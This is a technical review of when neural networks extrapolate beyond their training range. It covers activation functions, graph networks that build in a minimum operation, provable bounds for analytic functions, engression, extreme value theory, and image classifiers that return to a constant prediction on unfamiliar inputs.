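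Dakhmouche and Gorji ask more broadly why physical laws extrapolate better than networks. The Navier–Stokes equations describe both smooth and turbulent flow, whereas a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow badly. They attribute the difference to *structural variability*, which they measure through the differential equations that a model's building blocks satisfy. They prove that if a model's blocks lack this variability, some smooth function fits the data closely but is far from every function the model can produce. The proof covers only blocks that all satisfy the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients, so it does not apply to tanh units with adjustable weights.

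The argument about networks therefore rests on experiments with models that add together subnetworks of different depths. This design reduced the mean squared extrapolation error on a quadratic from 0.218 to 0.149. On electricity data, it reduced the error from 15.0 to 11.5 for the shortest forecasts, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 for the longest.

Whether it is better to level off or to continue in a straight line depends on the target. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering (2025)* gives an example from consolidation, the gradual settling of soil under a load. Three networks were trained on the first two years and predicted up to year 10. All fitted the training data to within about 3 mm. At year 10 the ReLU network predicted roughly 290 mm, 190 mm too much, and its root-mean-square error over the eight years after training was 104 mm. The tanh and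 sigmoid networks levelled off too early, but their error was only 32 mm because settlement also slows down.

On x² the ranking is reversed. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network between −3 and 3, and outside that range its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Because the output is bounded, the error keeps growing as x² does, although they describe the error as bounded. At x = 10, an output of 23 is too low by 77, while the ReLU network with bends at the integers is too low by 56.

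They also tested GELU, an activation function common in the transformers behind language models. A GELU unit computes xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its output approaches a rising line for large positive inputs and zero for large negative ones, so one might expect a GELU network to grow on one side and level off on the other.

That is true of one unit but not usually of a network. Reversing the sign of a unit's input weight moves its sloping side from right to left. Two units with opposite signs add up to

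xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x·erf(x/√2),

where erf, the error function, approaches 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The sum therefore grows like |x| in both directions. For any one-layer GELU network, the final slope on the right is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the units with positive wⱼ, and the final slope on the left is the same sum over the units with negative wⱼ.

This follows from the formula, but whether training produces units of both signs has to be measured. A network with 64 units trained on x² had 34 positive input weights and 30 negative ones, and its final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000. Of 15 networks of different sizes, 14 had outputs that grew without limit on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, so its output levelled off on the left. Closer to the data, between x = 3 and x = 6, the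 GELU network followed the parabola better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

Xu and colleagues found that a network extrapolates well when its activation resembles the target. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh only when the training range was wide, and they failed on quadratic, cosine and linear targets. Networks with the activation x² extrapolated a quadratic with two layers but not with four. Each layer of squaring doubles the degree, so a four-layer network computes a polynomial of degree up to eight, and any small leftover term of high degree soon dominates outside the training range. These results are empirical, since the theorems cover only ReLU.

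Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises beyond its data only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. Their claim that predictions diverge applies only to networks with unbounded outputs and no *normalisation* layers, which keep internal values within a standard scale. The predictions of image classifiers often return to a constant instead.

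### A minimum inside the network

Although these results seem to show that ReLU networks can extrapolate little except straight lines, by 2020 researchers had trained networks on small graphs and used them successfully on much larger ones. A *graph* consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes, like towns and roads. A *graph neural network* stores some numbers at each node and updates them in rounds. In each round, a small ReLU network processes each neighbour's numbers, and the node combines the results, usually by adding them up. All the nodes use the same small network, so a trained graph network can run on a graph of any size.

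Consider the problem of finding the shortest route from a starting node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating one update:

d[k][u] = min over neighbours v of (d[k−1][v] + w(v, u)).

Here d[k][u] is the shortest distance from the start to node u using at most k edges, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge between v and u. Suppose u has three neighbours at distances 4, 7 and 3 from the start, and the edges from them to u have lengths 3, 1 and 5. The sums are 7, 8 and 8, so the new distance is the smallest, 7. If every length is ten times as large, the sums are 70, 80 and 80, and the new distance is 70.

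If the graph network takes the minimum over neighbours, the small ReLU network only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, and the built-in minimum is exact for numbers of any size.

If each node adds up its neighbours' results instead, the ReLU networks have to produce the minimum themselves. One way is to turn each sum s into e^(−5s), add these values, and take −1/5 of the logarithm of the total. For sums of 7, 8 and 8, this gives 6.997. But the exponential and the logarithm are curves, which a ReLU network can approximate only inside its training range.

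Xu and colleagues generalise this into a hypothesis called *linear algorithmic alignment*. It holds that the whole network can extrapolate if the designer builds the nonlinear steps of a calculation into the architecture or the input, and leaves only linear steps for the ReLU networks to learn. Aguilar and colleagues did this for the sine wave by supplying sine and cosine features.

Xu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on shortest paths and on a simpler task, finding a graph's *maximum degree*, which is the largest number of edges at any node. For maximum degree, they trained on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and tested on graphs of 50 to 100. For shortest paths, they trained on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths from 1 to 5, and tested on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with edge lengths up to 10. The table gives their results as average percentage errors.

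| Task | Operation built in | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | Sum | 6.5% | 70.6% |
| Maximum degree | Maximum | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path | Sum | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Shortest path | Minimum | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Xu and colleagues also proved results for the maximum degree task. A network that adds up the values from all its nodes cannot extrapolate well on this task. One that takes their maximum learns the task exactly in the kernel regime, provided that all nodes start with the same numbers and the training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest degrees. Xu and colleagues had only measurements for shortest paths.

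Even with the right operation, a network needs suitable training graphs. In a path, where the nodes form a single line, the maximum degree is 2 whatever the length, so the rule "always answer 2" fits every example. The maximum version had an error of 94.5% on random graphs when trained only on paths, compared with 0.0% when trained on trees, whose degrees vary. The condition in the proof excludes both paths and complete graphs, in which every node connects to every other. But training on complete graphs gave an error of only 0.1%, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

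The shortest-path task needs different training graphs. Training on trees gave an error of 19.3%, possibly because a tree has only one direct route between any two nodes, so the examples never require a choice between routes. The error was 0.0% after training on a varied set of random graphs.

### A proof for shortest paths

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, later gave a proof for graph networks that take a minimum. In their simplest case, a network with five adjustable numbers learns a single Bellman–Ford update from eight graphs of one or two edges each. If all its outputs on those eight graphs are within 0.005 of the correct values, its error on any graph is at most 10% of the correct value plus 0.1.

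The general theorem covers larger networks and K updates, with a training loss that penalises every nonzero weight. Some of the training graphs cannot be solved accurately with fewer nonzero weights than the Bellman–Ford algorithm needs, so a network whose penalised loss is close enough to the minimum has exactly that many. Such a network reduces to a chain of multiplications, additions and minimums, and the remaining training graphs force the multipliers close to their correct values. The network's error on any graph is then at most proportional to the gap between its penalised loss and the minimum.

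In this argument, a low loss on a few small graphs guarantees the network's behaviour on all larger ones, because the architecture and the penalty exclude rival rules. No such guarantee is possible for an unrestricted learner, as the rival rules for the four points showed.

The theorem does not prove that gradient descent will reach such a low loss. Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of nonzero weights, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the weights' absolute values instead in their experiments. They report that training found networks that extrapolate.

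The theorem also fixes the number of updates. A network that performs K updates finds only routes of at most K edges, however large the graph. Xu and colleagues likewise used three updates and chose pairs of nodes whose shortest route had at most three edges, in both the training and test graphs. Their test graphs had more nodes and longer edges, but did not require more than three updates.

### Gravity as an input

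The third task of Xu and colleagues put the nonlinear step into the input. A graph network received the masses, positions and velocities of three stars, one heavy and two lighter, and predicted their velocities a moment later. By Newton's law, star v changes the velocity of star u in proportion to

m_v(x_v − x_u)/|x_v − x_u|³,

where m_v is the mass of star v, and x_v and x_u are the two positions. In the training data the stars were always at least 30 metres apart, and in one test they were between 1 and 20 metres apart. At 1 metre the pull is 900 times as strong as at 30, so a network that continues its last slope badly underestimates it.

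Xu and colleagues then computed this expression for every pair of stars and supplied it as an extra input. It contains no new information, because the network already had the masses and positions. But the change in velocity is now a sum of these inputs multiplied by a constant. In their tests, the average error fell from 11.0% to 1.5% at the new distances, and from 6.3% to 1.1% when they doubled the range of masses. Inside the training range it fell only from 1.2% to 0.7%.

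The new inputs at short distances are much larger than any in training, so the network still has to extrapolate, but now along a straight line. The input already contained most of Newton's law, so the network had to learn only the constant and the addition. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right operation often takes expert knowledge or a search through many models.

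## Assumptions that make extrapolation provable

By the no-free-lunch argument, we can prove a limit on a learner's error outside the training range only if we rule out some functions in advance. If we assume the target is linear, a ReLU network with training data in every direction recovers it everywhere, but few targets are linear. Weaker assumptions allow many more functions, but the guarantees are less precise or hold over a smaller region.

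### Extrapolation uncertainty

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) defines a measure of how much an assumption leaves undetermined outside the training range. For a class of functions, the *extrapolation uncertainty* U(δ) is the largest value of |f(x) − f′(x)| over all inputs x within δ of the training range and all pairs f and f′ in the class that agree everywhere on that range.

| Class of functions | Extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ |
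|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0 |
| Increasing, and no steeper than L | Lδ |
| No steeper than L | 2Lδ |
| Increasing | Unbounded |
| Continuous | Unbounded |

Two straight lines that agree on an interval agree everywhere, but two continuous functions that agree on an interval can separate arbitrarily fast just past its edge. If one stays flat and the other climbs with a slope of a billion, they differ by a million only 0.001 beyond the edge. If neither function is steeper than L, they can differ by at most 2Lδ at a distance δ past the edge, which is the width of the intervals beyond the range in the four-point example.

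The limit on steepness can also come from the data. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes work by Pfister and Bühlmann, who assume that a chosen derivative stays within the bounds it has inside the training range. For example, the sine is 0 at π and its slope between −π and π lies between −1 and 1, so under this assumption its value one unit beyond π must lie between −1 and 1. Applying the assumption to the second derivative gives a narrower interval, from −1.5 to −0.5, which contains the correct value of −0.84. The learner can get the bounds from the data but has to assume that they still hold outside the training range.

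### Analytic functions of one variable

A function is *analytic* if its Taylor series around each point converges to it nearby. Polynomials, exponentials and the sine function are all analytic. If two functions are analytic on the whole real line and agree on any interval, they agree everywhere, so the class of such functions has zero extrapolation uncertainty, as the class of straight lines does. Perfect data on the sine function from −π to π would therefore determine its value at 3π.

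That conclusion fails once the data contain any error. The sine and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial are both analytic and almost equal between −π and π, but they diverge soon outside that interval. In practice, one needs to know how far apart two analytic functions can be outside the range if they differ by at most a small ε inside it.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, answered this for equally spaced samples on [−1, 1], each wrong by at most ε. Their assumption involves two numbers, ρ and Q. The number ρ, which is greater than 1, fixes an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, whose half-axes add up to ρ. The function must extend analytically to the inside of this ellipse and stay no larger than Q there. The ellipse crosses the real line at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. Given enough samples, the error at any x between 1 and that limit is at most about

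Q/(1 − r) · (ε/Q)^α, where r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ and α = −log r/log ρ.

This leaves out a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. At x = 1, α is 1 and the error is proportional to ε. At the limit, α is 0, so better samples no longer reduce the error.

Suppose ρ = 3, Q = 1 and ε is one in a million. The limit is 5/3. At x = 1.25 the square root is 0.75, so r = 2/3 and α = log 1.5/log 3, about 0.37. The table gives ε^α without the other factors.

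| x | α | ε^α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.0003 |
| 1.25 | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 5/3 | 0 | 1 |

An error of one in a million at x = 1.25 would require samples accurate to about sixteen decimal places, slightly more than standard double-precision arithmetic provides.

Demanet and Townsend fit an ordinary least-squares polynomial and keep its degree M low. At x = 1.25, the part of the function that the polynomial misses shrinks like (2/3)^M, while the effect of errors in the samples grows like 2^M. At degree 5, the missed part is about 0.13. At degree 20, a sample error of one in a million becomes an error of about 1. The two errors are equal, at about 0.006, near M = log(Q/ε)/log ρ = 12.6, so the method uses degree 12, which takes about 640 samples. More samples do not improve the guarantee if the sample errors can be anything up to ε, but they do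 help if those errors are random and independent.

No other method can do substantially better. Demanet and Townsend construct a function that stays within ε of zero on [−1, 1] and then moves away from zero as fast as their error bound grows. Samples of that function on [−1, 1] could also be samples of the zero function with errors of at most ε, so no method can extrapolate both functions accurately from those samples.

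Training data can rule out particular values of ρ and Q. If ρ = 3 and Q = 1, some polynomial of degree M must stay within 3^(−M) of the function everywhere on [−1, 1]. For degree 5 that bound is about 0.004, but the best polynomial misses |x| by up to about 0.07, so accurate samples of |x| would rule these values out. But a function that follows the sine up to x = 1 and a straight line afterwards gives the same samples on [−1, 1] as the sine, so the samples can't show that it violates the assumption.

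The guarantee can also end too early. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth at every real x, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary number i. Its ellipse cannot reach i, so the guarantee ends at x = √2, or about 1.41.

### Networks and operators with many inputs

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) extends this approach to functions of many variables, even infinitely many. The training inputs are uniformly distributed on a box where every variable runs from −1 to 1. The test inputs can follow any distribution on a larger box, where variable i runs from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ. Standard guarantees add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions that remains however many examples there are. The new bound shrinks to zero as the number of noise-free examples grows.

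The assumption gives each variable a number bᵢ, which is small if the function is very smooth in that variable, and sets one overall budget B. The function must be analytic, and no larger than 1, on every combination of ellipses that satisfies

Σ bᵢ((ρᵢ + 1/ρᵢ)/2 − 1) ≤ B.

If all the variables have the same test range, from −ω to ω, the theorem requires

ω < (s + 1/s)/2, where s = (1 + B/Σbᵢ)^(p/(2−p)).

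Here p is a number between 0 and 1, and it can be small only if the bᵢ fall quickly. With m noise-free examples, the bound shrinks like (m/log⁴ m)^(1−1/p). The values in the table use a budget of seven times the sum of the bᵢ and omit the log⁴ m factor.

| p | ω must be below | Bound shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 1/m |
| 2/3 | 1.59 | 1/√m |
| 9/10 | 2.83 | 1/m^0.11 |

Extrapolating further therefore takes many more examples. The logarithm also matters in practice, since for a million examples log⁴ m is about 36,000 and m/log⁴ m is only about 27. The theorem doesn't give values for its constants, so it describes how fast the error shrinks but not how large it is.

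Adcock and colleagues describe a "blessing of high dimensionality". In one dimension, the error inside the range shrinks exponentially with the polynomial's degree, but the error of stable extrapolation shrinks more slowly. With infinitely many variables, the error inside the range shrinks only like a power of m, and extrapolating to a moderately larger box does not change that power. If the bᵢ fall fast enough, the test range can widen without limit from one variable to the next, though the error then shrinks more slowly.

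The proof covers polynomials, tanh networks and *neural operators*, which take a whole function as input, such as the initial state of a fluid. In the theorem, a neural operator represents its input as a sum of fixed patterns. The coefficients of these patterns serve as the variables, so test inputs can have larger coefficients on the finer patterns, which makes them rougher than any input in training.

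The result for tanh networks is consistent with the proof that every such network eventually levels off, because the networks in the theorem imitate polynomials throughout the larger box and level off only beyond it. Adcock and colleagues designed them for this purpose, and the hidden-layer weights can take only certain fixed values. The theorem establishes that the best-fitting network of this kind extrapolates, but not that a standard network trained by gradient descent does. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do no better than the polynomials they imitate. Computing the polynomial fit is generally impractical, because it requires solving a separate least-squares problem for every permitted set of terms.

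Their experiments used more conventional models, including a fully connected network for a formula that gives the weight of an aircraft wing, and a neural operator for the Navier–Stokes equations. In both cases the error outside the training range fell as the number of examples grew, though more slowly than the error inside it.

### Noise on the input

Ordinary regression models add noise to the output, so Y = g(X) + η. Shen and Meinshausen study models that add it to the input instead, so Y = g(X + η). An oven that runs a few degrees above or below its dial setting is an example, because the bread bakes at the actual temperature.

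Suppose g(x) = x², the settings X run from 1 to 3, and η is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The learner sees only the settings and the outputs, but it can work out the noise in steps:

1. At each setting the median output is g(X), because half of the noise is below zero. The medians therefore give g from 1 to 3.
2. At X = 2, 90% of the outputs are below 7.84. The median output is 7.84 at X = 2.8, so the 90th percentile of the noise is 0.8.
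3. At X = 3, 90% of the outputs are below 14.44. The noise has the same distribution there, so g(3.8) must be 14.44.

Higher percentiles extend this to x = 4, where the noise reaches its limit. The argument works only if g keeps increasing and the noise does not depend on the setting. If the noise were added to the output instead, 90% of the outputs at X = 3 would be below 9.8, which is the median plus 0.8 and gives no information about g beyond 3.

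Shen and Meinshausen prove that a learner with perfect knowledge of the output distribution can recover the function g as far as x_max + η_max, where x_max is the edge of the training range and η_max is the largest possible noise. Their theorem covers smooth, nonlinear functions that always increase or always decrease, with bounded, symmetric noise. If the slope is also at most L, the extrapolation uncertainty of the median at a distance δ past x_max is zero for δ up to η_max, and beyond that it falls from Lδ to L(δ − η_max).

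More noise therefore allows extrapolation farther beyond the training range. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so in theory the whole function can be learned. In practice large values are too rare for this, since normal noise exceeds four standard deviations only about once in 30,000 draws. In simulations with training inputs up to 2 and a noise standard deviation of about 1, the estimated medians were accurate up to about x = 4.

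A method that fits only the mean or the median cannot use this information. The method that Shen and Meinshausen call *engression* trains a network g(x, ε) that takes an input x and a random number ε and returns one possible output. Training minimises

E|Y − g(x, ε)| − ½E|g(x, ε) − g(x, ε′)|,

where E is the average and ε and ε′ are independent random numbers. The first term keeps the network's outputs close to the observed ones. On its own it would make them all equal to the median. The second term rewards spread, and the total is smallest when the two distributions match.

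Shen and Meinshausen compared methods on 590 prediction problems made from real data. In each problem, all the test inputs were outside the training range. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above the best method's on the same problem. The figures for engression and the networks are averages over many training settings.

| Method | More than 30% above the best | More than double the best |
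|---|---|---|
| Engression | 14% | 2% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Linear quantile regression | 38% | 13% |
| Network, squared error | 60% | 21% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |
| Network, absolute error | 64% | 26% |

The gap was smaller when cross-validation chose the settings. The network trained on absolute error exceeded the 30% mark in 22% of problems, compared with 12% for engression.

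These results do not confirm the assumption about noise. The experiment used nearly every pair of variables in both directions, and the assumption must be false in at least one direction unless the relationship is linear. Shen and Meinshausen see the results as evidence of robustness. Part of the explanation may be that engression can extrapolate along a straight line when the noise is really on the output. For a quadratic function and two training inputs, they prove that it converges to the straight line through the two points. If the function is x² + x and the inputs are 1 and 3, that line is 5x − 3, which gives 17 at x = 4 instead of 20. The results for linear regression show that straight lines suited many of these data sets.

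The training data can contradict the assumption that the noise is added to the input. Under that assumption, the 90th percentile of the noise must be the same at every setting where the learner can check it, and a curved function with the same spread of outputs everywhere fails this test. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because the noise could instead be on the output, with a spread that varies with X in just the right way. The highest outputs at X = 3 would then have nothing to do with g(4), and g could change direction immediately after 3.

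Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since adapted the idea to text in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. In both training and use, their model inserts synonyms at random places in the preceding words before predicting the next one. They report better predictions on text outside the training data, but they derive their guarantees from a different theory from engression's.

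### Regular tails

The central limit theorem describes the average of many observations under weak assumptions about their distribution. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the largest observations. For most well-known distributions, the part above a high threshold u is close to a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(X > x, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

The number σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large values are relatively common. If γ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if it is negative, there is a largest possible value.

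Suppose 5% of an insurer's claims exceed £100,000, and σ is £20,000. The formula then gives the amount that one claim in 100,000 exceeds.

| γ | Amount exceeded by one claim in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | £182,000 |
| 0 | £270,000 |
| 0.1 | £369,000 |
| 0.2 | £549,000 |
| 0.3 | £892,000 |

The answer depends heavily on γ, which the statistician has to estimate from the k largest observations. The estimate is noisy when k is small, but increasing k brings in ordinary observations that the formula describes poorly.

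Engelke and colleagues review how to use such results in supervised learning. One application is classifying inputs far larger than most of the training data. The method first rescales each variable so that a value exceeded by one observation in 100 becomes 100, and one exceeded by one in 1,000 becomes 1,000. It then assumes that, among very large inputs, the direction from the origin no longer depends on the distance. Jalalzai and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under this assumption and some technical conditions, a classifier that uses only the direction comes arbitrarily close to the best possible error far from the origin.

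In practice, one trains such a classifier on the k largest inputs and discards their size, so it gives (3,000, 1,000) the same label as (300, 100). As with the sine and cosine features, this turns extrapolation into interpolation, since a new input can be far outside the training range and still lie in a direction the training data covers. The error guarantees depend on k, not on the total number of examples. A similar result holds for regression if the output is bounded.

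For unbounded outputs, Engelke and colleagues describe *progression*, a method Buriticá and Engelke proposed in 2024. It converts X and Y to a common scale, the Laplace distribution, on which rare values are much closer together. A value exceeded once in 1,000 observations becomes 6.2, and one exceeded once in a million becomes only 13.1. In many cases, the median of the converted Y is close to ax + bx^β for large x, where β is less than 1, so the curve is nearly a straight line. Buriticá and Engelke show that the relative error stays under control beyond the data, but only up to a distance that depends on the number of examples.

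Another application extrapolates to extreme outputs while the inputs stay within the training range. An example is estimating the flood level that a river exceeds once in a thousand years under given conditions. A forest or a neural network first estimates a moderately high quantile for each input, such as the 95th percentile. A generalised Pareto distribution, whose σ and γ can vary with the input, then extends the estimate to rarer levels.

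A learner can partly check these assumptions against the data. If the tail is regular, the estimate of γ should stay about the same when the threshold rises, and a classifier trained on the 1,000 largest inputs should agree with one trained on the 100 largest. Stricter checks use fewer observations, and no check can test the assumptions beyond the largest observation. With γ = 0.2, the largest of 10,000 claims would typically be about £350,000. If the insurer's policies cap every payment at £500,000, those claims would still fit the formula well, with no sign of the cap.

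## Image classifiers on inputs unlike their training images

The sine wave has a single input, so its training range is an interval. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has separate brightness values for red, green and blue. The range of a set of photographs is less obvious.

One definition counts a prediction as interpolation if the input lies inside the *convex hull* of the training inputs, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If each input is a single number, the hull is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest. If the inputs are points on a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

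*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that nearly every new image is an extrapolation by this definition. An input lies outside the hull if it goes further than all the examples in any one direction, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many directions. The paper cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about inputs spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new input falls inside the hull approaches zero if there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. For d = 100, that number is about 11 trillion.

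However, a classifier's layers turn an image's raw pixels into a list of features, and new images might lie inside the hull of the training images in terms of those features. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes 512 features and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 10 features picked at random, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull of the training images. The share was 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30, and adding more features cannot raise it. The researchers conclude that image classifiers almost always extrapolate, and that being outside the hull is therefore a poor indicator of whether a prediction will be right.

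### Distance instead of the hull

Suppose the training inputs are 360 points spaced one degree apart on a circle. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbours, is outside the convex hull of the training inputs by only 0.00004 of the radius. The centre of the circle is inside the hull but a full radius from every training input. Most learners would do better at the new point than at the centre.

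Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) makes this objection in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, using small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A second network compressed the 128 features of the last hidden layer into a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and almost all test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. With 16 numbers, about half did, and the distance from a test image to the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether the test image lay inside the hull.

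Compression can move points into the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had shown this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others. Eight standard methods for drawing such data in two dimensions each put at least one corner in the hull of the others. But Bonnasse-Gahot's result about distance does not depend on the compression, because accuracy also fell with distance in the original 128 features.

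We still have to choose how to measure the distance between images. Moving a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by the width of one stripe changes many of its pixels but hardly changes what it shows. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) builds on a theorem by Pedro Domingos, which expresses a trained network's prediction as its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training examples. A training example counts for more if changing the network's parameters would affect the outputs for that example and the new input in similar ways. Two images can be far apart in pixels but close by this measure, or the reverse. The paper's extension of the theorem to training on random batches assumes smooth activations, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

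### The optimal constant solution

A network that had to ignore its input would give the same output every time. The *optimal constant solution* is the output that would then minimise the training loss:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and the yᵢ are the N training outputs. For squared error, f* is the average output. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the right class, it is the share of each class in the training data. On CIFAR-10 that is 10% for every class.

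In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023; conference version 2024), Kang, Setlur and colleagues used eight data sets to test whether predictions move towards this constant on unfamiliar inputs.

| Data set | Training inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | The same kind of photographs with noise, blur or other damage |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | Sketches and artistic versions of the same classes |
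| OfficeHome | Product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| Living-17 and Non-living-26 | Photographs of living things and of objects | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images | Skin images from patients in other countries |
| UTKFace | Faces, labelled by age | Blurred faces |
| Amazon | Product reviews | Reviews by other users |

The image networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The only transformer was DistilBERT, a small language model used for the Amazon reviews. Some networks learned to classify, some learned to predict the reward for each possible answer with squared error as the loss, and others predicted a normal distribution for a quantity such as age.

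Kang and colleagues scored how unfamiliar a set of images was by computing features with a pretrained ResNet-18 and training a linear classifier to tell those images from the training images. The score is the average probability that this classifier assigns to the correct source. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They acknowledge that the score can mislead. If the training photographs show cars of every colour, a test set of only red cars would get a high score even though the network handles red cars well.

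For all three losses, the predictions were closer to the optimal constant solution on data with a higher score. The networks that predicted a normal distribution increased their variance on unfamiliar images. Shrinking outputs would not explain that increase, though they could explain the classifiers' predictions, since a classifier whose class scores are all near zero gives every class nearly the same probability.

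The evidence from text is weaker. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may have produced part of the effect.

### Why the predictions return to a constant

Each layer of a network multiplies its features by weights and adds a constant called a *bias*. Suppose one unit computes 2a + 0.1b + 0.5 from features a and b, where a varies across the training images and b stays near zero. A familiar image with a = 1 and b = 0 gives 2.5. An unfamiliar image with a = 0 and b = 1 has features of the same overall size but gives 0.6, of which 0.5 is the bias.

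Kang and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. On rotated digits and noisy photographs, less of the features lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights respond, and the signal passing through the weights shrank, especially in later layers. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. In ResNet-50, a larger network, the features and signals changed in the same way between ImageNet photographs and sketches.

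Kang and colleagues' proof covers a simpler case, with two classes, ReLU units, infinitely small training steps and no bias before the last layer. In a deep and wide enough network, each layer's weights respond strongly to only about one direction, and features with little component along this direction lead to a small output. They hypothesize, but don't prove, that the features of unfamiliar images have little component along it.

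The proof also does not show that the remaining bias is the right constant. The bias depends only on the training examples that are hardest for the network to separate. If 90% of examples belong to one class but the hardest ones are evenly split between the classes, the bias is zero and the network returns to even odds instead of 90%.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. The first is *adversarial* inputs, which are images altered slightly to change the classifier's answer. Adversarial digits had a higher unfamiliarity score than ordinary ones, but their predictions were further from the constant. The second is impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. It raised the predicted ages of faces, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, whereas blurring the same faces moved the predictions towards the constant. In both exceptions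 the features grew instead of shrinking, which fits the proposed mechanism but means that unfamiliarity alone does not make the features shrink.

A model's return to the constant prediction can be hard to notice. For a model that estimates age from faces, it is the average age, which is a plausible answer for any face. Similarly, a forecast in which an extreme storm returns to a familiar strength looks like an ordinary forecast.

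### Abstaining on unfamiliar images

The training loss determines the constant, so a designer can choose a loss whose constant leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for naming each class and for abstaining, then selected the action with the highest predicted reward. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

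With ten equally common classes, any particular class is right for a tenth of the training images, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The optimal constant solution is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a network abstains if its predictions move far enough towards these values. If the prediction for the best class starts at 1, it falls below 0 after moving 22% of the way to −3.5.

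An ordinary classifier behaves differently because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data. Its constant prediction is 10% for each class and 0% for abstaining. If it returns to that prediction, it still outputs a class and gets an average reward of −3.5.

Kang and colleagues compared a reward-predicting network with a classifier on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome, Living-17 and Non-living-26. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and outperformed the classifier by a growing margin, while the classifier almost never abstained. They also computed an upper bound by using the unfamiliar images to adjust a classifier's confidence, then letting it abstain when its confidence fell below the best threshold. The reward-predicting network came fairly close to this bound.

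The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline, though. Naming a class has a positive expected reward only if its probability is above 80%, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, and anyone who knows the rewards could apply that threshold to the confidence a classifier outputs. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not better than the best existing ones.

The method also depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of the training images in a medical data set show harmless moles, the constant for "harmless" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. That is higher than the 0 for abstaining, so a network that returned to the constant would call every unfamiliar mole harmless.

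Abstaining on every unfamiliar input, even where it works, can withhold answers that the training data determine. Rocha and colleagues tested models on a radial chirp, a ripple whose frequency changes with distance from its centre. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Distance-based uncertainty estimates were highest for those queries.

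### High confidence far from the data

An earlier result seems to contradict the return to a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

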